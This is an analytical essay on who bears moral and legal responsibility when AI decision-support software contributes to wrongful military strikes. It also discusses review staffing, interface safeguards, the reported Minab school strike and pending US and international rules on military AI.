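Sparrow (2007) reports in *Killer Robots*, a paper on autonomous weapons, that armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. The same reasoning seems to apply even better to decision support, where a person approves each strike.

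Artillery officers know roughly how widely their shells scatter, while the colonel may have no idea how often the software miscounts civilians. Her ignorance does not excuse her, because it is a reason to be more careful. A better objection to holding her responsible is that she may not have chosen to work at this speed. If a general told her to clear 180 proposals an hour, that order left her 20 seconds for each.

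### Blaming those who set the pace or built the software

The general satisfies the conditions for blame more fully than the colonel does, at least for the policy of rushed reviews.

| Person | What they could have done | What they knew | Time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel | Refused the strike | She had not checked the site | 20 seconds |
| General who set the pace | Allowed longer reviews | Reviews were too short for checks | Weeks |
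| Official who authorised the software | Required a warning about old images | How the software had performed in tests | Months |
| Developer | Built the warning | The software's general limits | Months or years |

None of these people knew about the queue, but the general could foresee that some strikes would kill people whom a proper review would have noticed. Calling the pace necessary would be a poor defence if the only reason for it was to reach a daily total.

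If the general and the colonel could each have prevented the deaths, both may deserve a great deal of blame. Blaming one does not reduce the blame the other deserves.

Developers are to blame if they were negligent. Sparrow argues that if they told the buyer about a limitation, responsibility for it passes to whoever uses the system anyway. A developer would therefore have a good defence if it had warned the army that the software relied on old images, but not if it had hidden this.

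In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person of high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. The prestige of the office would be the reward for accepting this risk. Such an agreement could settle who has to answer for a strike, and perhaps who is legally liable. It is much less clear that it could make that person to blame for the strike, because agreeing to answer for an act is different from committing it.

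### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. Normally an operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and then strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it.

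Matthias adds that people cannot properly supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them. An officer using decision-support software can face both problems. He does not think society will give up such machines, so he wants moral and legal ways to deal with the responsibility gap.

Sparrow draws a stricter conclusion about weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe at least that much respect to the people we kill and to their families. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers who could be responsible:

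- The programmers could not predict or control what the machine would choose.
- The commander's orders influenced the machine but did not determine its choice.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that using the weapons would be unethical.

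Sparrow argues that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but that a version of it returns when people depend on an AI's judgement. His example is a fighter pilot whose display labels each aircraft as friend or foe. If the display labels a friendly aircraft as a foe and the pilot shoots it down, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible.

The responsibility gap seems smaller for most decision support. The colonel could have refused, and the software went wrong because its image was old, not because it had learned to do something unforeseeable. Even when nobody can predict individual errors, their number may be predictable. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a general who has officers approve a thousand without checking them can expect about a hundred mistakes. Matthias replies that a statistic cannot rule out a particular error, and so does not settle who is responsible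 for it. That is right about the engineer whose lift fails once, but the general has chosen a policy knowing roughly how many mistakes it will produce.

Others deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create one, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a military machine. Someone can therefore always answer for the result, though it doesn't follow that someone always deserves blame.

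Sometimes nobody is responsible, and that can be acceptable. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm with a twenty-minute signal delay, and the rover falls into a hole. Society treats the loss as an accident and bears the cost. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war too, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. An army that approves thousands of targets at 20 seconds each could come close to that situation if it also excused everyone involved.

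### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, is more concerned with misplaced blame than with missing blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored problems with a filter for weeks.

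In 2018 a self-driving Volvo operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver was at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system was in control. Attention soon turned to the driver, who had been looking down and who, when Elish wrote, was the one who might face criminal charges. Elish questions whether anyone could do the driver's job well, since people are bad at monitoring a machine for hours and then taking over instantly.

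An officer who has 20 seconds per target may not have time to judge each one, but the army can still say that a human made every decision. If a strike goes wrong, the army has a record of who approved it.

The concept has limits, which Elish mostly acknowledges. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Operators also don't always take the blame. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Many commentators were also quick to blame AI for the Minab school strike. Calling an officer a crumple zone also requires showing that the blame belongs elsewhere. The colonel had full control over her own approval, even though she had little over the pace, so she deserves some blame, but less than she would get if the investigation stopped with her.

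### Simpson and move 37

Simpson argues in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that a commander may be unable to judge an option even with plenty of time.

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the commentators. Fan Hui, the European champion, said that humans never play such a move "because it's bad". AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The move, which Simpson calls "unpredictable brilliance", turned out to be crucial, and AlphaGo won the game.

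He gives several reasons why AI makes such moves. AlphaGo had played far more games against itself than any person could play, and had kept tactics that humans had dismissed. It was also designed only to win, regardless of margin, so it would choose a 90 percent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 percent chance of a large one. In simulated dogfights, an AI beat human-controlled fighters 5–0 and relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which are so dangerous that pilots are not allowed to practise them.

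Planning software could surprise a commander in the same way. Simpson imagines it recommending sending a tank into a town, where commanders normally send soldiers on foot because enemy infantry can easily destroy tanks in streets. The software may have calculated that the town has hardly any enemy infantry, and that the tank can dislodge the enemy before they finish their defences around a vital bridge. But the commander may see only a plan that looks likely to lose a tank.

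Simpson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of AI's military advantage will come from plans that human commanders would not have chosen.
2. A commander cannot judge such a plan by accepted military principles, because the plan goes against them.
3. She can therefore rely only on what she knows about the system's general reliability.
4. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the institutions that develop, buy and authorise the system.
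5. So if she uses the system as instructed and the plan fails, she is not to blame. If anyone is, it is mainly those who authorised and regulate it.

If the software's surprising plans succeed 80 percent of the time and the commander's own plans 60 percent, she would be right to follow the software, and she would not have acted badly when it fails. Simpson accepts that nobody may be to blame for some deaths, if the expected good was large enough to justify the risk to innocent people.

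He then extends the conclusion to plans that surprise no one. Once an army has authorised the software, he argues, commanders lose both the blame and the praise for its decisions. He foresees a "post-heroic era of warfare" with no more Nelsons or Napoleons.

Simpson considers an objection from medicine, where some ethicists oppose AI diagnosis, even when it is more accurate, because patients have a right to understand and share in decisions about their treatment. Simpson replies that patients may accept a worse outcome for the sake of an explanation, but commanders may not do the same when other people's lives are at stake. If an army knows that the software's plans work better and put troops and civilians at less risk, its commanders have a duty to follow them.

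The argument is persuasive about some plans, but commanders can evaluate some surprising ones. Fan Hui later explained that move 37 made all the earlier stones work together. A commander with a few hours could test the assumption behind the tank plan by having her staff search the town for infantry. Simpson also admits that training cannot reproduce a real enemy, who adapts. He concludes that commanders will always need some trust in the software, but it also means that an 80 percent record from exercises may not hold in a war.

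The extension to ordinary plans is harder to accept. Simpson still requires the commander to confirm that the situation suits the software, which can be demanding. Software that estimates civilian harm from images doesn't suit a village whose latest image is nine days old. The colonel could have noticed that without understanding how the software works.

Simpson's case is much stronger for plans that risk a force's own tanks than for plans that endanger civilians. Suppose the software recommends bombing a barn that looks unimportant, with a family in the farmhouse next door. The commander can find out about the family, but if she cannot see any military advantage, she has nothing to weigh their deaths against. She cannot learn from the software's good record what this strike would achieve.

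### Command responsibility

Under article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against them. This rule was written for human subordinates and fits software badly, though it looks promising for AI because it punishes a failure to supervise.

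- **The subordinate.** *A Weapon is No Subordinate* argues that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between individuals, and that control over a weapon is a different kind of control.
- **The crime.** A commander is liable for someone else's crime, and software cannot commit one.
- **The knowledge.** Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that commanders often lack technical expertise, which makes it harder to say what they should have known.
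- **The response.** A commander can discipline a soldier, but can only switch off or repair a program.

With decision support there is at least a human subordinate, because the colonel approved the strike. The general could be liable for failing to stop her, but only if she committed a crime. Prosecutors would usually have to prove intent and knowledge, and she can truthfully say that she knew nothing about the queue. If that defence succeeds, there may be no crime for which the general can be liable, so rushed reviews could protect both of them in court even though both acted badly.

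*Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* lists other routes to a conviction, including instigation and aiding and abetting. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, use the war in Gaza to argue that decision-support systems are opening a dangerous "accountability chasm". They want judges to adapt command responsibility and the rules on accessories, but they reject strict liability, which would allow a conviction without proof of fault. It would give commanders a powerful reason to be careful, but it would also punish some commanders who had been careful.

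*Command Responsibility* (2021) is more favourable to the doctrine, treating it as a model for defining what human control of autonomous weapons should involve. This is compatible with the criticisms, because the doctrine's duties to know, prevent and respond could describe what a good commander does with software even if a court could never treat the software as a subordinate.

### From human control to human command

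Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, 42 states supported the phrase in a joint statement to a UN expert group in September 2025. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier surveys that found four common elements in definitions of meaningful control: trained users who receive clear information, the means and time to intervene, a well-tested system, and a framework for accountability. The colonel did not have the second element in full, because there was no time to use the available means of intervening.

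Hepworth and colleagues think this standard requires too much supervision. Constant control removes the advantage of an autonomous machine, and an enemy can jam the radio link that control depends on. They instead propose "meaningful human command", based on mission command, in which many Western armies tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and leave the method to them. Humans would judge the goals, limits and acceptable risks in advance, and the machine would act within them.

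Devitt introduced the term in 2023 with a somewhat different model, the directives in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would work through many scenarios in simulation, with fast events slowed down enough for a person to follow, and then write an "advance control directive", so that the deliberation happens in advance, when there is time for it.

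Devitt acknowledges that the comparison is weak. She writes that a wealth of evidence shows medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients cannot foresee every choice. She hopes machines will do better because designers can restrict them to a limited set of actions.

The fictional example in Hepworth and colleagues' paper shows how hard that restriction may be to keep. An unmanned vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses the middle one and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7 percent detour. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves this afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

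Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, and for an ambulance it probably is. But suppose the limit had been five civilian deaths, the only available strike would kill seven, and the radio had failed. Software that put the commander's broader purpose above the limit would then launch the strike, which the limit was meant to prevent. The ambulance example involves no civilians and no attack, so it doesn't test the hardest kind of delegation.

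### When judging in advance is enough

A commander can judge an option in advance instead of on the spot when the relevant facts are known and unlikely to change. A ship's captain can decide in the morning that the guns may fire at any incoming missile over open sea. The captain knows what a missile will do and that nobody lives on the water, so judging each missile separately would add very little. The captain would need to reconsider the decision if the ship sailed into a busy harbour.

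The depot is different because the decisive fact was the queue. A general could decide weeks ahead that fuel depots are worth attacking, which bombs to use and that no strike may go ahead without a recent image. These decisions would save the staff time and would probably have prevented the villagers' deaths. But nobody could judge that early whether the deaths at this depot on this evening would be proportionate.

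The law similarly allows commanders to assess an attack long before it happens, as in deliberate targeting, but the assessment has to concern that attack, and they must call it off if new facts make it unlawful. A casualty limit set in advance cannot replace this assessment, because it does not account for what the particular strike would achieve. Devitt likewise says commanders must determine proportionality for themselves in the circumstances. A directive could therefore authorise attacks in advance where there is good reason to expect no civilian harm, if a person or system reliably confirms this at the time. Where civilians are likely to be present, a directive can narrow the options, but a person still has to judge the attack.

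Deciding in advance also makes blame easier to assign, because the people who write the directive have the time and information that the colonel lacked. If the general's directive allowed strikes based on nine-day-old images, the general would be mainly to blame for the deaths at the depot. If it required a fresh image and the colonel approved the strike without one, she would be mainly to blame. If a drone had filmed an empty yard at half past six and the villagers had arrived just before the bomb fell, too late for the aircrew to see them, perhaps nobody would be to blame, though the army would still owe their families an explanation.

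## What the concern demands of designers and commanders

A directive that requires a recent image before every strike works only if the software shows how old the image is and someone has time to look at it. Designers decide what appears on the screen and when the software will accept an approval, while commanders decide how many people review options and how many strikes to ask for. Both have remedies, though researchers have tested few of them on soldiers.

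### Fewer options, with more about each

The simplest remedy for a backlog is for the software to hold options until someone can review them. It could still generate thousands, but it would group similar ones and show perhaps three distinct ways to deal with each target. For the fuel depot, these might be a large bomb at seven in the evening, a smaller one at two in the morning, and a strike on the supply bridge, and the list should also include waiting.

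Each option would come with its main assumptions, the age of its data and the expected civilian harm. If the colonel had seen that the estimate of three deaths counted only people in the nearest houses and relied on an image nine days old, she would have had two reasons to stop.

Holding options back barely slows decisions when reviewers are already the bottleneck. But the software might hold back the wrong ones, especially if its ranking leaves out civilian harm. Staff could guard against this by reviewing a few randomly chosen withheld options on every shift.

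Some evidence supports showing more detail, which led to more thoughtful evaluations in the Israeli experiments. But the date of an image may not be enough by itself. Albergotti notes that reviewers who saw only the outdated information on Minab had little reason to doubt that it was a military site. Old and new images side by side would have shown them the new walls and the separate entrance.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

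Some interfaces require an extra step before people can accept a machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such interfaces on 199 people, who had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. These extra steps significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

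The designs benefited people who like mental effort more than others, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An army should therefore expect complaints about such a feature, and a supplier that wants satisfied users may be tempted to remove it.

In targeting, the officer could write down who is probably at the depot, and what the strike would achieve, before the software shows its estimates. This might take two minutes and should make the officer less likely to anchor on those estimates. An officer who has nothing to write down learns that the review has not really started. But the participants were choosing ingredients rather than targets, and nobody was pressing them for answers, so the results may not carry over to targeting.

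### Warnings, blocks and buttons

Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about old intelligence on Iran. The New Arab describes these warnings as repeated, so a more prominent one would probably have made little difference. A stronger remedy is to have the software block approval until someone has refreshed the intelligence.

A careless officer could get past a simple block by attaching any new photograph of the roof. A better block would require a named person to compare the new image with the old one and record what had changed. Commanders would also need a way to override the block when a missile is incoming. For planned strikes, an override could require a senior officer's name and written reason, so that whoever chose to skip the check is responsible for that decision.

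Blocks could slow operations a great deal. According to The Decoder, some of the target data that American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. A strict block would have stopped many strikes there until analysts rechecked the targets. That delay would have been a real military disadvantage, but it would also have shown how many targets nobody had checked recently.

Rejecting an option should take no more effort than approving it. If approval takes one tap and rejection requires a form, a tired officer has a reason to approve. Janes (2026) reports trials in which a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Palantir's head of British defence work told Janes that the system was "adaptable to the requirement of the military", so armed forces can presumably request a more demanding approval step. The software could prompt for a short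 reason either way and include a third button for "not reviewed". If time runs out, the option should lapse. These measures add a few seconds per decision, and the case for them rests more on common sense than on experiments with officers.

### What ten people can review in a shift

An army has to set its review standard before it matches the number of reviewers to the flow of options. Otherwise the number of options will determine the standard. The figures below are illustrative, and the army would have to choose its own minimum time for each type of decision. The 90 minutes is the time the staff spent on the depot.

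| Type of option | Officer time | Lawyer time | Share of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military equipment in open country, recent image, no civilians expected | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 60% |
| Fixed military site with some civilians nearby | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 30% |
| Site that civilians use, such as the depot | 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 10% |

Suppose a cell of eight officers and two lawyers works a twelve-hour shift. Handovers, briefings and meals leave each person eight hours for reviewing.

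1. The officers have 64 hours between them and the lawyers have 16.
2. Delays grow steeply as a staff approaches full capacity, so the cell plans to use only 80 percent of this time. That leaves 51.2 officer hours and 12.8 lawyer hours.
3. With this mix, the average option needs 33 minutes from the officers and 8.7 minutes from the lawyers.
4. The officers can therefore handle 93 options and the lawyers 88. The cell may receive 88.

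The limit depends on how many lawyers are available, so adding officers would not raise it. If one lawyer fell ill, the limit would drop to 44 and the officers would be idle for more than half of their planned review time. The mix of options matters just as much. If every option resembled the depot, the cell could handle only 25, and it would need drones to watch the sites in the meantime.

When AI generates more options than reviewers can evaluate in a shift, the commander can call in more reviewers or leave the remaining options for the next shift. The commander could also relax the standard, but should have to do so in writing and for everyone, so that a junior officer does not end up relaxing it alone on a night shift.

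Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that the software helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign, or about 342 a day. If reviewers rejected one option in five, they would have to review about 428 a day to approve 342. Five cells, or fifty people, could do this. If every target were as difficult as the depot, it would take about 180 people.

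These are small numbers for the American military. The Independent reported that its programme for reducing civilian harm had about 200 people before the cuts. Not all of them reviewed targets, but the comparison suggests that the military could staff a decent standard of review even at a very high pace, though the surveillance might be harder to supply.

Staffing has fallen, however. *Integrated AI* quotes Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, as saying that 20 people now do targeting work that would normally take 2,000 intelligence officers. Under the standard above, 20 people could form two cells, one for each half of the day, and together review 176 options. Wahlquist works for the company that sells the software, and he may not have been counting lawyers or reviewers outside the targeting team. But if an army keeps only enough people to produce targets, it may have too few to evaluate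 them.

### Rewards and the authority to stop

More reviewers will not help much if superiors still reward volume. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, offered the 13,000 targets as an example of "using AI at scale" and described the result as "magic on the battlefield". That count rises whether a missile hits a headquarters or a school. Armed forces could instead report how many strikes hit what was described in the target file and how many achieved their purpose. This would not slow any strike, but analysts would have to investigate afterwards, and units might exaggerate these figures too.

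Staff also need the authority to delay decisions, because a block can only catch problems that a designer foresaw. A drone operator who notices people queuing for heating oil should be able to put a hold on the strike, and the commander should be able to lift that hold only by giving a written reason. Some holds would prove unnecessary, and a few would let a real target escape.

Formal authority may be of little use if people expect to be punished for using it. Cohen describes how a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment of earlier American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites undercut President Trump's claims about them and outraged the White House and the Defense Secretary. The agency's director later lost his job. Cohen does not prove that he lost it because of the assessment, but a captain deciding whether to hold up a strike might still fear similar punishment.

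### Logs and planted errors

Logging review times and rejection rates takes almost no effort and would reveal approvals made in twenty seconds. The logs become less reliable once officers know that superiors judge them by these figures, so the logs are more useful for finding overloaded teams than for grading individuals.

Planting errors is a better way to test whether officers are really evaluating proposals. The organisers mix invented proposals with known faults among the real ones, such as a strike on a depot whose file contains a recent report of a clinic next door, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags.

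Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Unlawful proposals should also be rare if the software works well, so reviewers may miss a larger share of them. Looking for an object is much simpler than judging proportionality, though, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

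Two planted cases per shift would take up about 2 percent of the ten-person cell's allowance. Results would come in slowly, and after ten shifts a cell that had caught 18 of 20 planted cases could still have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The organisers would also need a reliable way to cancel any approved planted proposal before it reached an aircrew.

### A pause after grave civilian harm

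In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, Hudson (2026) proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically trigger three responses. The military would suspend the system in comparable missions, independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the public would get an account of the system's role. He borrows the idea from the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once its service has failed more than an agreed amount.

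Hudson accepts that the comparison is imperfect. An error budget sets in advance how much failure is acceptable, and few governments would want to publish how many schoolchildren's deaths they would accept. His own rule depends on the word "grave", which someone would have to define before another strike went wrong.

A stop rule could have mattered after Minab. Cohen's sources said that the first two stages of damage assessment indicated American responsibility within a week, when about a month of the 38-day campaign remained. But if the military had stopped using Maven for planned strikes, staff might have drafted the same strikes by hand from the same outdated database. The pause would have protected civilians only if it also covered every target with old intelligence. An enemy could also try to trigger a pause with faked evidence, so the rule would need a quick way to check claims, and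 it should exempt defensive fire.

### Maven after Minab

The American military changed its procedures after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. The military also added more open-source information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

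These changes are suited to what went wrong. Hudson points out that the Minab school had a public website with photographs of its students, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automated checks against services such as Google Maps. Identifying a clinic that opened in a basement last week and has no website would still require someone to watch the street.

Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a school could remain listed as a naval base even after the software flags it. The US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing problems with the main database in 2020. It is unclear from public accounts of the changes whether a flag now blocks approval. If commanders can bypass it, as they reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings, the new version still depends on their patience.

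Checking flags also takes work. Suppose that 10 targets in a list of 1,000 have become civilian sites, and that the software catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It would raise 108 flags, of which nine would be correct. At half an hour per flag, ten people could check them all in a day, for a total of 54 hours of work, but after a morning of false alarms they might start dismissing flags without looking. The software would miss the tenth civilian site, and officers who trust the improved software might examine that site less closely than before. Neither Central Command nor Palantir has published error rates for the new checks.

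### What existing rules require

American policy on human judgement is mostly about weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't specify how much time that judgement requires, and it largely leaves out software that only proposes targets or plans to a person.

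In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee moved to fill that gap. Its version of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon extend its rules to AI that supports operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst, called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but thought it would be hard to loosen the restrictions in time as AI improves.

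Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them. Several of the bills include parts of the remedies above.

- Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review.
- Adam Schiff's would have operators assess whether outputs comply with the law, and would require tests with a realistic civilian presence.
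- Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that AI systems for the use of force make errors no more often than trained people do.
- Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton's would make the Pentagon study how AI affects its personnel's skills.

Slotkin's test would be useful, but it would not limit the number of strikes, so total errors could still rise. Just Security's main criticism is that none of the bills specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. An officer who has to validate hundreds of recommendations in a hurry might satisfy most of the bills.

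The House provision and the Senate bills were still proposals in July, and Congress usually passes the defence bill in December. Until then, commanders remain responsible for targeting decisions, but the law does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in targeting, according to a CNN article carried by ABC 17 News. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", but that could be true even if an officer spent only twenty seconds on each one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged Congress to prohibit rubber-stamping and warned that federal law does not clearly require real human control even when AI-enabled weapons select and kill people.

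On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that does not write laws, held a hearing on the subject. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a better guide to the critics' concerns than to how the military reviews its targets.

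British policy covers decision support more directly. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and a 2024 directive, JSP 936, applies to defence AI in general. British targeting doctrine also divides the review between two people. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that a legal adviser considers whether the force *could* strike lawfully, and a policy adviser considers whether it *should*. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a neighbouring country hostile. The division makes one adviser responsible for the second question, but both advisers need time.

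The ICRC has made the most specific recommendations for decision support. It has called on armed forces to allow enough time for human deliberation, review operations afterwards, and retest or suspend AI systems that raise concerns about reliability, safety or legality. Hudson cites this in support of his stop rule, although the recommendations are not binding and the ICRC leaves the decision to suspend a system to the armed forces.

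Governments held exchanges on military AI at the United Nations in Geneva in June 2026 under General Assembly resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing from that month, drew attention to Israel's automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. The UN exchanges cover more than its separate talks on autonomous weapons, so they are better suited to discussing review standards for decision support. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states on such matters, and states seem far from agreeing on anything as specific as review times.

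### The cost of slower review

The main objection to all these remedies is that an enemy who skips them will act first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thinks a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful in a war with China because the pace and scale would be far greater. In its plan for reducing civilian harm, however, the Pentagon insisted that the plan's methods could be scaled up to such a war.

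Deptula is right that nobody can spend 38 hours on each of several thousand targets while missiles are landing. A standard that varies by type of decision partly solves this problem. A war with China would presumably involve many warships and missile launchers far from any civilians, and the cell in the example spends ten minutes of officer time on such a target. Ports and airfields beside cities would take much longer, but many are fixed, so analysts could study them before a war.

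Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who also testified at the September hearing, questions whether speed brings the advantage its supporters expect. "Leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory," he told Newsweek (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. This is good evidence that hitting 13,000 targets does not guarantee success, but much weaker evidence that slower strikes would have done better, because the war might have gone even worse if more Iranian launchers had survived the first week.

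Other shortages may slow a campaign before review does. Stanley himself asked whether American supply chains could sustain a pace of 13,000 targets in 38 days for months or years. If a force has missiles for only 100 targets a day, reviewing 300 a day gives it little beyond a wider choice of targets. Careful review, however, helps it avoid wasting missiles on a building that stopped being a base ten years ago.

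Summers accepts that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but concludes that they should redesign it instead of giving it up. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay human, and to use AI to improve oversight. He argues that restraint is a strategic asset because allies and local people cooperate more readily with a force they trust. This is plausible for a long war fought alongside other countries, but it will persuade fewer people on the first night of a war, when the benefits of restraint are months away and the enemy's launchers are about to move.
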